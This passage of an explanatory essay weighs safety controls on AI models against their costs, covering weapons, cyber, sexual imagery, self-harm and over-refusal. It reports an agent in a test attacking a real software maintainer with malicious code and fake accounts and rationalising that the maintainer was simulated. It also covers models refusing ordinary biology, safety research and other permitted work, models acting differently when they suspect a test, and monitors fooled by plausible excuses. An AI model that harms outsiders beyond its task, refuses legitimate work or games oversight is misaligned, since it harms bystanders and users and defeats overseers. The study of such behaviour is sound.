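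Governments also press companies to remove limits. The US Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company objected to contract language that would have allowed the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. An appeals court upheld the label in September 2026. In that dispute, a developer's control over its model checked state power, although the check depended on one company's willingness to lose business. This complicates the claim that such controls only concentrate power.

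### How supporters of controls reply

One reply is that developers have speech rights too. A newspaper can turn down an article, and a speechwriter can refuse to work for a politician. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the US Supreme Court reasoned that social media companies express themselves when they select and arrange other people's posts. A company that trains its model to avoid propaganda could claim similar protection, but the courts might not agree. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output is speech.

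This argument works best against the state, because it gives companies a reason to resist demands for political refusals and official definitions of neutrality. It helps the students in Brisbane much less, because their complaint is about the company. It also assumes that somebody made a choice. If Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the Thai king because of patterns in its training data, the refusal may not express the view of anyone at Google. A hidden limit is even harder to defend as expression, because it is meant to go unnoticed by the audience.

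A second reply is that narrow controls need not restrict opinion. A classifier that looks for steps in making nerve agents does not need to flag a limerick about a president. The Oversight Board's results give this some support. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused more than 70% of the requests for violent material and none of the requests for flyers or limericks that were merely critical. However, they also refused violent material less often than the other models did. Among the stricter models in the table, Llama 4 Maverick came closest to refusing violent material while allowing criticism. It refused 91% of violent requests and none of the criticism of permissive governments, but 30% of the criticism of restrictive ones. Eight models are too few to establish that making a model more cautious about violence also makes it more cautious about politics, but developers have good reason to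 test for this.

Developers can also expand a narrow control. Fable 5 launched with both classifiers for weapons-related subjects and limits on building rival AI models. Better engineering can keep a classifier to the subjects its developer listed, but only outside pressure, competition or law can stop the developer from adding more.

Critics and supporters agree most readily on disclosure as a remedy. The Oversight Board wants companies to publish how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output, at every stage from training onwards. It also wants them to tell users when a legal restriction, company policy or government pressure has shaped an answer, and to identify the restriction and its jurisdiction. Models give unreliable reasons for their refusals, so this information would have to come from the company's own records. The Board also wants developers to explain their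 safeguards to the firms that build products on their models. Forethought suggests that companies publicly pledge not to use hidden interventions and eventually let outsiders check. The pledge would give employees grounds to report a violation.

These measures would have addressed most of what Lambert and Mowshowitz disliked about Fable 5. They would do less about the accidental patterns that the Board may have found, because a company can't disclose a bias it hasn't discovered. If the students in Brisbane saw a notice that Thai law had influenced an answer, they would know to try another model, but that would help only if another model would write the flyer.

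## Which dangers are said to need controls on the model

Supporters of controls on the model usually have a short list of dangers in mind, starting with biological weapons. Developers don't need to block uses such as making protest flyers, and the case for controls has to be made separately for each danger.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Nobody can undo an epidemic, so blocking requests that could help someone start one can be worthwhile even when almost everyone who asks is innocent. The dispute is mostly about how much a model would help a person who meant to do it.

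*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial on this question. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks in a real laboratory. The tasks stood in for the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was a harmless one used in gene therapy. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 access to the internet only. The models ran without safety classifiers, so those filters can't explain a weak result.

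Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. That difference was not quite statistically significant among everyone enrolled, but it was among those who attended nearly every session. People with models were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

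Participants' records may explain why the effect was small. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

The trial is weak evidence that models make no difference. So few people completed the core tasks that the researchers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if a model had doubled the odds of completing them. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to finish.

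Anthropic reached a more worrying conclusion about a later model, Fable 5. In August 2026, it announced that the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated that model as reaching its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, which is lower than its threshold for help with new kinds of weapon.

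The trial and the company's assessments could both be right, because they concern different models. Hong's participants had models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only two weeks before the trial ended.

Developers mostly test a model with questions, or ask people to write a plan and have experts mark it. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, people with the model scored about 2.5 times as high on a written plan as people with only the internet. These tests don't measure whether someone can do the lab work, and a person with an excellent plan can still fail by killing the cells.

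The people of concern also differ from the undergraduates in the trial. A trained biologist can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions than a novice. Anthropic's announcement cites an assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain biological and chemical weapons programmes, which would have their own laboratories and experts. A trial of undergraduates is weak evidence of how much a model would help those experts. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, which is what a company has to consider before a release. But Anthropic's announcement gives no figures for the uplift, so outsiders have to take much of its conclusion on trust.

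The usual proposals for biological risks are to filter the training data, run classifiers, and give verified scientists a less restricted version. Telling harmful requests from legitimate ones is hard because so much of biology is dual-use. Scientists grow live pathogens to make some vaccines, and they developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but that the effect might not last if somebody fine-tunes the model.

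Narayanan and Kapoor object that the hard part of making a biological weapon is the physical work. Hong's trial supports them on novices, most of whom failed in the laboratory whatever help they had. But their objection is a better argument for answering ordinary laboratory questions than for answering questions about dangerous pathogens, where even a little help to the wrong person could be disastrous.

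Chemical weapons raise the same problem on a smaller scale, because a chemical doesn't reproduce. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and a large budget, and its 1995 nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people. There is less public evidence about how much models help with chemical weapons than with biological ones. The case for a narrow block is still good, since few people outside specialised laboratories have a reason to ask how to produce a nerve agent.

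### Cyberattack

Hacking ability is easier to measure because researchers can run the whole test on computers. They give a model a practice network, ask it to break in, and see how far it gets. In May 2026, AISI reported that the length of the cybersecurity tasks models could complete alone had been doubling every few months, and that the pace was increasing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to carry out one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish.

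These scores measure capability, not uplift, which is how much a model adds to what an attacker can already do. A practice network may have no security team watching it, and a skilled attacker may already have tools that do much of the work. The scores also depend on the test's setup. AISI found that models solved harder tasks when they were allowed more computing power, so a test with a low limit can understate what an attacker would get. In July it reported cheating in all of its cybersecurity evaluations, which could make a model look more capable than it is.

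Even so, the trend is a good reason to take the danger seriously. A novice gains much more from handing a whole task to a model than from following written advice. Cyberattacks differ from biology in this respect, because an AI agent can do most of a cyberattack itself, while Hong's participants had to do everything by hand.

The difficulty is that defenders need the same skills. AISI's engineers used leading models to search their research platform for security mistakes. AISI has also worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders can use advanced AI to stay ahead of attackers.

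This changes the calculation for blocking. Suppose an attack would do 10,000 units of harm and a block would prevent a fifth of it. If an innocent user loses 1 unit when blocked, the developer should block whenever more than about 1 in 2,000 of the people asking intends harm. If the typical innocent user is defending a hospital and loses 50 units because a dangerous flaw stays open for longer, the threshold rises to about 1 in 40.

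Anthropic lets its public model look for flaws but keeps exploit-writing for verified professionals. This is probably about the right place to draw the line, because an anonymous user has fewer good reasons to need a working exploit than a list of flaws.

Saxe's case for making advanced cybersecurity skills widely available in closed models is strongest for large firms that fix their software quickly, and weaker for a small hospital, which may run flawed software for months after a fix exists. Blocking these skills in closed models delays access to them by less than it used to. AISI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

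### Sexual images of children and images made without consent

Even Narayanan and Kapoor agree that models should refuse to make sexual images of children, because no context makes such an image acceptable. These images do harm even if no child was abused to make them. Some show real, recognisable children, and others can lead investigators to waste time trying to identify and rescue a child who doesn't exist.

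The amount of AI-generated child sexual abuse material is growing quickly. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it taken down, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. The count partly depends on where analysts looked, but better searching is unlikely to explain an increase of that size.

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is an example of a popular product that lacked this control. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok to produce sexualised versions of photographs of other people, mostly women but also some children. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

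The group estimated those totals from a sample of 20,000 images. It counted pictures of people in swimwear as sexualised and did not look at what users had typed, so the 3 million include some images that nobody would object to. The number made without consent is unknown, but even a small fraction of the 3 million would mean a very large number of victims in 11 days.

On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of users without making the images less harmful. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. About a week after its first change, xAI said it would stop Grok on X from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters then tested Grok again, using photographs of themselves and one another. It produced sexualised images in response to 45 of their first 55 requests, including some where they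 had told it the person did not consent. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same or nearly the same requests.

That comparison is good evidence that a control on the model can work here. Software for undressing people in photographs existed long before Grok, but users had to find it. Grok made the ability available to everyone on a large social network, alongside the victims' photographs. The "uplift" in this case is more convenience than skill, and a model that refuses these requests removes that convenience.

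Downstream controls matter as well. The same company ran the model and the network, so it could also have removed the pictures and suspended the accounts. Only the police, website hosts and the law can deal with offenders who run an open image model on their own computers.

The serious disagreement is over sexualised images of adults. Because a model can't check consent, a reliable block also stops consenting adults and some artists and sex educators. A developer could narrow the block by refusing to sexualise uploaded photographs while allowing more freedom with invented characters. People still couldn't sexualise photographs of themselves, but that seems a small loss compared with what happened on X.

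These safeguards are unusually hard to test because in many countries it is a crime to create a sexual image of a child, even for a developer checking whether its model will refuse. In November 2025 the British government proposed allowing authorised organisations to carry out such tests.

### Self-harm and young users

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations that included explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is around 1.2 million people. Many of them would have been in distress anyway, so the estimate doesn't show that the chatbot made anyone worse.

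In a survey that Ryan McBain and colleagues published in November 2025, about 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for advice when they were sad, angry or nervous. More than 90% of those users called the advice helpful. This is weak evidence that the advice was good, since people can find bad advice comforting, but it suggests that many young people would be disappointed if chatbots stopped answering.

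The reason for acting at the model is that there may be nobody else in the conversation. A physician reads the answers from the clinic's tool, but a teenager using a chatbot at night may be alone with it. The danger may also have little to do with information, so comparing what people can find with a model and with a search engine would miss it. In suits against developers over several deaths, families allege, among other things, that a chatbot encouraged despair or discouraged the person from seeking help. Researchers can't ethically run a trial that exposes at-risk people to a harmful chatbot, so the evidence consists mainly of individual cases, surveys and tests of what models answer.

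Developers train models to withhold details about methods of self-harm, respond with sympathy and suggest a crisis line. OpenAI has also introduced parental controls and software that estimates a user's age. But it acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which lonely people are likely to have.

A blunt refusal can also do harm. Someone who tells a chatbot something they have told nobody else may take a stock message as a rejection and stop looking for help. Reviews of the research have found no sign that asking people about suicide makes them more suicidal, so there is little reason to avoid the subject altogether.

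McBain and other researchers tested for this problem in 2025 by asking three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had rated how risky each question would be to answer. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the least risky questions directly and never directly answered the riskiest. Google's Gemini was less likely to answer directly at any level of risk, even when asked for basic statistics. Each question was a single message, so the test didn't measure how the chatbots behave after hours of conversation.

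Training the model to refuse would also affect products that other firms build to help people. A charity's counselling tool has to discuss self-harm frankly, and a tool for training counsellors may have to play the part of somebody in crisis. These are good reasons for the developer to control how the model answers without banning the subject. The physician's question about painkillers and the liver could also come from a person who has swallowed them. A refusal might delay her treatment by hours, while a safe completion that told her to go to hospital at once might save her life.

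### Help with building more powerful AI

A model that is good at AI research could help people build a stronger model with weaker safeguards. Supporters of limits on such help argue that it could add to every other danger on the list. Someone who can't get past a classifier might instead use an AI agent to build a system without one. In October 2026 AISI published a small-scale test of whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information. A developer gains less from restricting access to such a tool if agents can often rebuild it.

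Public evidence about how much models help is hard to interpret because much of it comes from the companies that build them. People's own impressions may also be unreliable. In a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, sixteen experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had saved them time. Models have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is almost no guide to current ones, but companies could still make the same mistake when estimating their own progress.

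When Anthropic restricted this kind of help in Fable 5, some critics thought it was protecting its own lead. A practical objection is that a block would probably prevent little of the harm from the organisations that could do most with the help. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of chips, so these organisations are mainly large companies and governments, and many have good models of their own.

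The control would also restrict people trying to make AI safer, because a researcher studying how a model learns to deceive writes much the same training code as one trying to make a model more capable. Even without a deliberate limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused safety research tasks in tests, citing concerns about the direction of the research or about taking part in their own training.

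Of the dangers listed, this one provides the weakest case for screening users' requests. Rules for the few companies that train the most powerful systems would address it more directly, and would cover the developers' own research as well as their customers'.

### Harmful actions by the model itself

A model working as an agent can do something harmful even when nobody asked for it. With every other danger on the list, someone asks for help or at least starts the harmful conversation.

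On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Testers had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the testers had deliberately left internet access on and Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

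Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated characters. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was an honest mistake by replaying the situation without an internet connection. A long task produces more text than a model can handle at once, so software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or stopped it to ask about the maintainer.

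With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. Even with all 16, it attacked in every run where it carried on with the task. The researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, which stopped it in all but 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause harm, while the sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never did. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

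Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 showed a kind of motivated reasoning. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was not. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants that the maintainer was an AI agent, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers counted favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would let the model continue. The researchers suspect that training which favours finishing tasks is responsible, but they knew too little about Anthropic's training to establish this.

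They also ran eight models through 100 invented cybersecurity challenges to see whether the behaviour was peculiar to one incident.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to complete an attack on an outsider | Main stated reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
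| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 scored zero, but it mostly held back when it met or expected obstacles, so it might attack if the job were easier. The scores for newer Claude models are also hard to interpret, because those models suspected much more often that they were in a test of alignment and may have behaved well because of it. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra, however, stated in its reasoning in 89% of runs that its tool results were fake, and it might act differently if it believed they were real.

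Incidents on this scale appear to be rare. After four earlier cases in which a configuration mistake let Claude reach the open internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. Such a scan could miss some, because a model that gives a plausible excuse for its actions may also persuade the model checking them. Järviniemi and colleagues say this is why Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents.

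Filters on users' requests are little use against this danger, since the testers had asked for something legitimate. The developer has to change how the model behaves during a task or check its actions as it works. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, takes the first approach. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, reports that the code bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. It also requires a model to fail at a task rather than work around the rules, whereas Mythos 5 worked around the rules in AISI's test.

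*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page code is meant to guide the development of models from 2027. Microsoft had not used the draft in training at the time of publication, so there are no results to judge it by. The replay study suggests that the company will need to test its models in the middle of long, frustrating tasks, because a model that can state a rule when asked may still break it.

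Critics of relying on the model want barriers around it. Kapoor and Narayanan favour security measures for agents over more work on alignment, and the incident strongly supports their view. If the internet had been disconnected, the model could not have reached the maintainer, whatever it decided to do. AISI (2026) similarly concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. An off switch is also more dependable if it works without the model's cooperation.

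But an agent confined to a sealed computer isn't much use to most customers. A company that lets an agent send emails, edit software or spend money has to rely partly on the agent's training, which only the developer can improve for everyone. The developer doesn't need to guess a stranger's intent here, as it does in the phishing example.

### How the dangers compare

The table ranks the dangers by the worst single event each could plausibly cause. A ranking by the number of people already harmed would probably put sexual images first. The second and third places are the least certain because they depend on how capable and independent future systems become.

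| Danger, from most to least severe | Severity | Evidence of uplift | Ease of telling harmful from harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Extreme and irreversible | Mixed: little measurable effect on novices in 2025, but Anthropic reports significant uplift from Fable 5 | Moderate for dangerous pathogens; hard for general biology |
| Harmful actions by the model itself | Possibly extreme; no real-world harm in AISI's incident | Strong evidence that it happens in tests; uplift doesn't apply | Very hard, because the request is usually innocent |
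| Help with building more powerful AI | Possibly extreme, but indirect | Weak, and mostly from developers | Very hard, because safety research looks the same |
| Chemical weapons | High, but limited to the place of attack | Thin | Moderate |
| Cyberattack | High, though victims can often repair the damage | Strong for capability; weaker for harm outside tests | Hard, because defenders ask for the same things |
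| Sexual images of children and images made without consent | Severe for each victim, with very many victims | Strong: Grok made such images quick and easy to produce | Easy for children; harder for adults, because the model can't check consent |
| Self-harm | Death of the user, with many people at risk | Unclear: individual cases and surveys, but no trials | Moderate, though a refusal is often the wrong response |

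## What legitimate users lose when requests are blocked

Hardly anyone who asks an AI model about viruses or software flaws means harm, so even an accurate classifier will block far more innocent people than guilty ones.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

Suppose a developer receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It therefore stops 95 harmful requests but also blocks about 100,000 legitimate ones, so fewer than one in a thousand of the blocked requests is harmful.

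If the developer cuts the error rate to 0.1%, the classifier still wrongly blocks about 10,000 harmless requests, and fewer than one in a hundred of its blocks are correct. For half of its blocks to be correct, it could wrongly block only 95 of the nearly 10 million harmless requests, or about one in 105,000.

In the first version, the classifier blocks about 1,050 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops. It can still be worthwhile if the harm it prevents outweighs the users' losses, and the same test applies to blocking a single request.

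The figures also don't show how wrong blocks are distributed among users. Suppose biologists send 100,000 of the 10 million requests and receive half of the wrong blocks. The classifier would then wrongly block about 50,000 of their requests, or half, while its overall error rate stayed at 1%. The chance of a wrong block also grows with the length of a task. An AI agent that sends 50 requests, each with an independent 1% chance of a wrong block, has about a 39% chance of hitting at least one.

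Counts of blocked requests also don't show what happens after a block. An attacker may reword the request and get an answer, so 95 blocked requests may amount to fewer than 95 failed attacks. Some honest users stop asking, and the counts leave out the questions they never sent.

### Biology on Claude Fable 5

At its launch in June 2026, Fable 5 passed nearly all biology questions to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) gives two reasons why blocking only those questions might no longer be enough: well-resourced groups might seek help with very risky research, and the models had become much better at practical scientific work.

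One example is a step in designing adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. An Anthropic model had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. It did better than specialised protein models, though Anthropic hadn't trained it for this task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

Anthropic could have delayed Fable 5 until it had a more precise classifier, but it thought building one would take weeks or months. It released the model in June instead, which let programmers and lawyers use it while the classifier still blocked some legitimate requests from biologists.

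The biologists whose requests were blocked were missing a lot. Anthropic reported that its protein designers did parts of their work about ten times faster with Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable. In blind comparisons, its scientists preferred Mythos's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Both figures are Anthropic's, for its own product, but the second is a fairly direct estimate of what a biologist loses when a request falls back to Opus. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, describes general biologists who matched specialists when they worked with Mythos and finished in 16 hours an analysis that would have taken an estimated 72.5 working days.

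Users soon found that the block covered much more than research. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, complained that Fable flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk, according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Silicon Canals, a news site, reported blocks on questions about mRNA vaccines and prions. It also reported that a researcher at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling triggered the classifier in Anthropic's programming tool even when the only input was "Hello".

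According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and search results. A disease modeller whose files are full of disease models may therefore trigger a block whatever they type.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports a small test from around the time of the launch. Its unnamed author gave Fable 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test, 15 from each of eight subjects. The classifier blocked 43 of them (36%): all 15 on high-school biology, 11 on virology, nine on college chemistry and eight on college medicine. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

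Fifteen questions per subject are too few for precise rates, and the worse result for high-school biology than for virology could be chance. But the test leaves little doubt that the classifier was blocking ordinary coursework. The author also ran the questions through Anthropic's programming tool, where a block produced an error message instead of an answer from Opus, so automated work there could stop altogether. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) similarly reports that some users' sessions ended mid-task.

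In Anthropic's tests, the classifier rules it rewrote in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic expected the largest improvement in everyday health and educational questions, such as interpreting lab results, and said clinicians would get more help too. Fable still passed virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to an older model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

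The loss to users probably fell by much less than 85%, because users lose little when a blocked question is easy and Opus can answer it almost as well. Suppose that of every 100 fallbacks before the update, 90 were everyday questions on which the user lost 1 unit each, and 10 were professional questions on which the user lost 50 each, for a total of 590 units. If the update removed 85 of the everyday fallbacks and none of the professional ones, the loss would fall to 505 units, or by about 14%. The real proportions aren't public, but the update clearly helped patients and students more than drug designers.

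Little changed with Fable 5.2, released in November. Anthropic still doesn't recommend any Fable model for professional biology or drug development, and says a "large fraction" of dual-use biology questions will fall back to another model, now Opus 5. After a switch, the conversation stays on Opus unless the user changes it back.

Biologists may also have to pay for requests that are blocked. To discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, and it charges separately for the reply from Opus. Firms that build products on Fable have to set up the fallback to Opus themselves. If the company behind the clinic's note-taking tool hadn't done so, a physician whose question about liver damage triggered the classifier would get no answer from either model.

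### What tests of over-refusal show

The first tests for unnecessary refusals used harmless questions that sounded dangerous. Recent models do well on most of these, according to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026). But on a harder set called OR-Bench-Hard, a classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model declined another 6.2%. Almost three quarters of the unnecessary refusals therefore came from the classifier, and a developer can fix those without retraining the model. The result also means that a question passed from Fable to Opus 5 may be blocked a second time.

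General tests provide little evidence about specialists. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models for help designing and analysing proteins. It used 47 sets of three prompts, and within each set only the protein changed. One set asks for a molecule that binds tightly to a human protein, then to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, then to a bacterial toxin on a US list of dangerous agents. The researchers sent every prompt to every model five times. They also separately tested 15 prompts that any careful model should refuse.

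On average, the models refused 20% of the prompts about harmless human proteins, 34% of those about the middle group and 42% of those about the most dangerous, but the rates varied greatly between models.

| Model | Refused harmless prompts | Refused prompts about the most dangerous proteins | Refused clearly harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
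| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

The refusal rate for harmless prompts more than doubled from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. Opus 4.6 already refused every prompt in the last two columns, so the stricter version could not improve on that on this test. Grok 4.20 also refused every clearly harmful prompt, but only 3% of the harmless ones. Evidently, a developer can catch plainly worded requests for something dangerous without blocking most ordinary protein research.

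Real attackers disguise their requests, though, and *RefusalBench* doesn't include disguised requests. Anthropic may have needed a wider safety margin to catch them, in which case Opus 4.7's extra refusals could have provided some protection that the table doesn't show. The benchmark may also understate what legitimate users lose. Weidener and colleagues count refusals of the most dangerous group of prompts as successes, but they worded those prompts as legitimate research, and a molecule that binds to a toxin might be the start of a treatment.

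The researchers work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence and had run into these refusals themselves. They point out that a refusal is especially disruptive in automated research, where software passes a protein through a series of steps. If a model independently refused each of five steps 20% of the time, only about a third of runs would finish. In practice, a model tends to refuse the same kinds of task every time, so some projects would run smoothly and others would never finish. Anthropic's models refused 10% of harmless requests to predict a protein's structure but 84% of those to design an enzyme.

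Refusals can make newer models less useful for some scientific work than the ones they replace. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that some newer models score lower on biology tests than older models in the same family because they refuse risky tasks, although scores are still rising overall.

Refusals also harm people outside science. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked 18 model configurations for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority, or that allowed for a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of 14,650 requests. In more than half of all cases they discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience, but this often made no difference to whether they helped. People will disagree about which rules are unjust, and another AI model did the scoring, so the exact figure isn't very informative.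 The pattern still suggests that refusal training can teach a model to avoid a type of request without weighing the circumstances.

### Defenders who have to wait

Security teams lose time when a model refuses to take apart a piece of malware or explain a working exploit. Talos, the threat research group of the technology company Cisco, calls this the "safety penalty". It argues that only defenders face this penalty, because attackers can run an open-weight model that doesn't refuse, or remove the safety training from one that does.

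Its main example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. When Hugging Face sought help investigating the break-in from the commercial model it normally used, the model refused. The company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Hosting open models is Hugging Face's business, so most organisations would have found the switch much harder.

Cisco sells security products and networking equipment, so it could benefit if customers followed Talos's advice to run models under their own control. Talos also urges security teams to measure how often models refuse their requests, but it gives no refusal rates or estimates of lost time. The Hugging Face case shows that a refusal can delay an investigation, but one case can't show how often this happens.

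Attackers also aren't entirely free to switch tools. Talos says that state-sponsored groups moved to models on their own machines after developers banned them. They presumably had some reason for using the commercial models first, so the bans may have hindered them. Open-weight models aren't always permissive, either. Kimi K2.6, whose weights are public, refused more of the protein prompts than any other model in *RefusalBench*. Determined attackers can remove such refusals, as can skilled defenders.

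What a security professional loses depends on the task. In the small test of Fable 5, the classifier blocked none of the 15 exam questions about computer security, so it probably didn't react to the subject in general. Some hands-on work is blocked, however. After someone reported a way past Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, even though the company said the technique had given access only to routine defensive work.

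In September, Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity with Fable 5.1. On its help page, the company still tells people doing routine security work to expect high fallback rates on any Fable model, including 5.2.

Verification removes many of these blocks, but a defender has to arrange it before an attack. Anthropic aims to decide on applications at its lowest tier in two days, which would be much too slow for a hospital whose records a criminal is already encrypting. Large companies with permanent security teams can apply in advance, but a small hospital may not discover that it needs access until its model refuses to help.

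### Who gets trusted access

Trusted access is the developers' main reply to professionals who complain about false positives, and it could help them a great deal. The biologists who sent 100,000 requests had half of them blocked. If verified biologists sent 60,000 of those requests and the developer lifted all their blocks, 30,000 wrong blocks would disappear. That would cut the overall block rate from 50% to 20%, but the remaining 20,000 blocks would all fall on biologists without verification, who would still have half their requests blocked.

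Trusted-access schemes suit established institutions best. OpenAI asks applicants for trusted access in biology to verify their identity, their affiliation with an organisation and their authority to apply on its behalf. The research must also fit the institution's mission. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work, but its special access programme is only for selected institutions.

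A university with a legal department and a biosafety committee can meet these conditions fairly easily. A three-person start-up might have the skills but lack the required documents. Students usually depend on a supervisor to apply on their behalf, and someone between jobs has no institution to name.

Even established researchers had to wait. Anthropic announced plans for a biology programme when it launched Fable 5 in June, and reported eleven weeks later, on 27 August, that it had enrolled the first participants. That day it also offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. Applicants must be principal investigators (heads of research groups) or equivalent at an academic or nonprofit institution, but they can then add the other researchers in their lab. Anthropic said that biologists and chemists on the plan would still be limited to Opus models, so they would not get the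 model that Anthropic's own protein designers were using.

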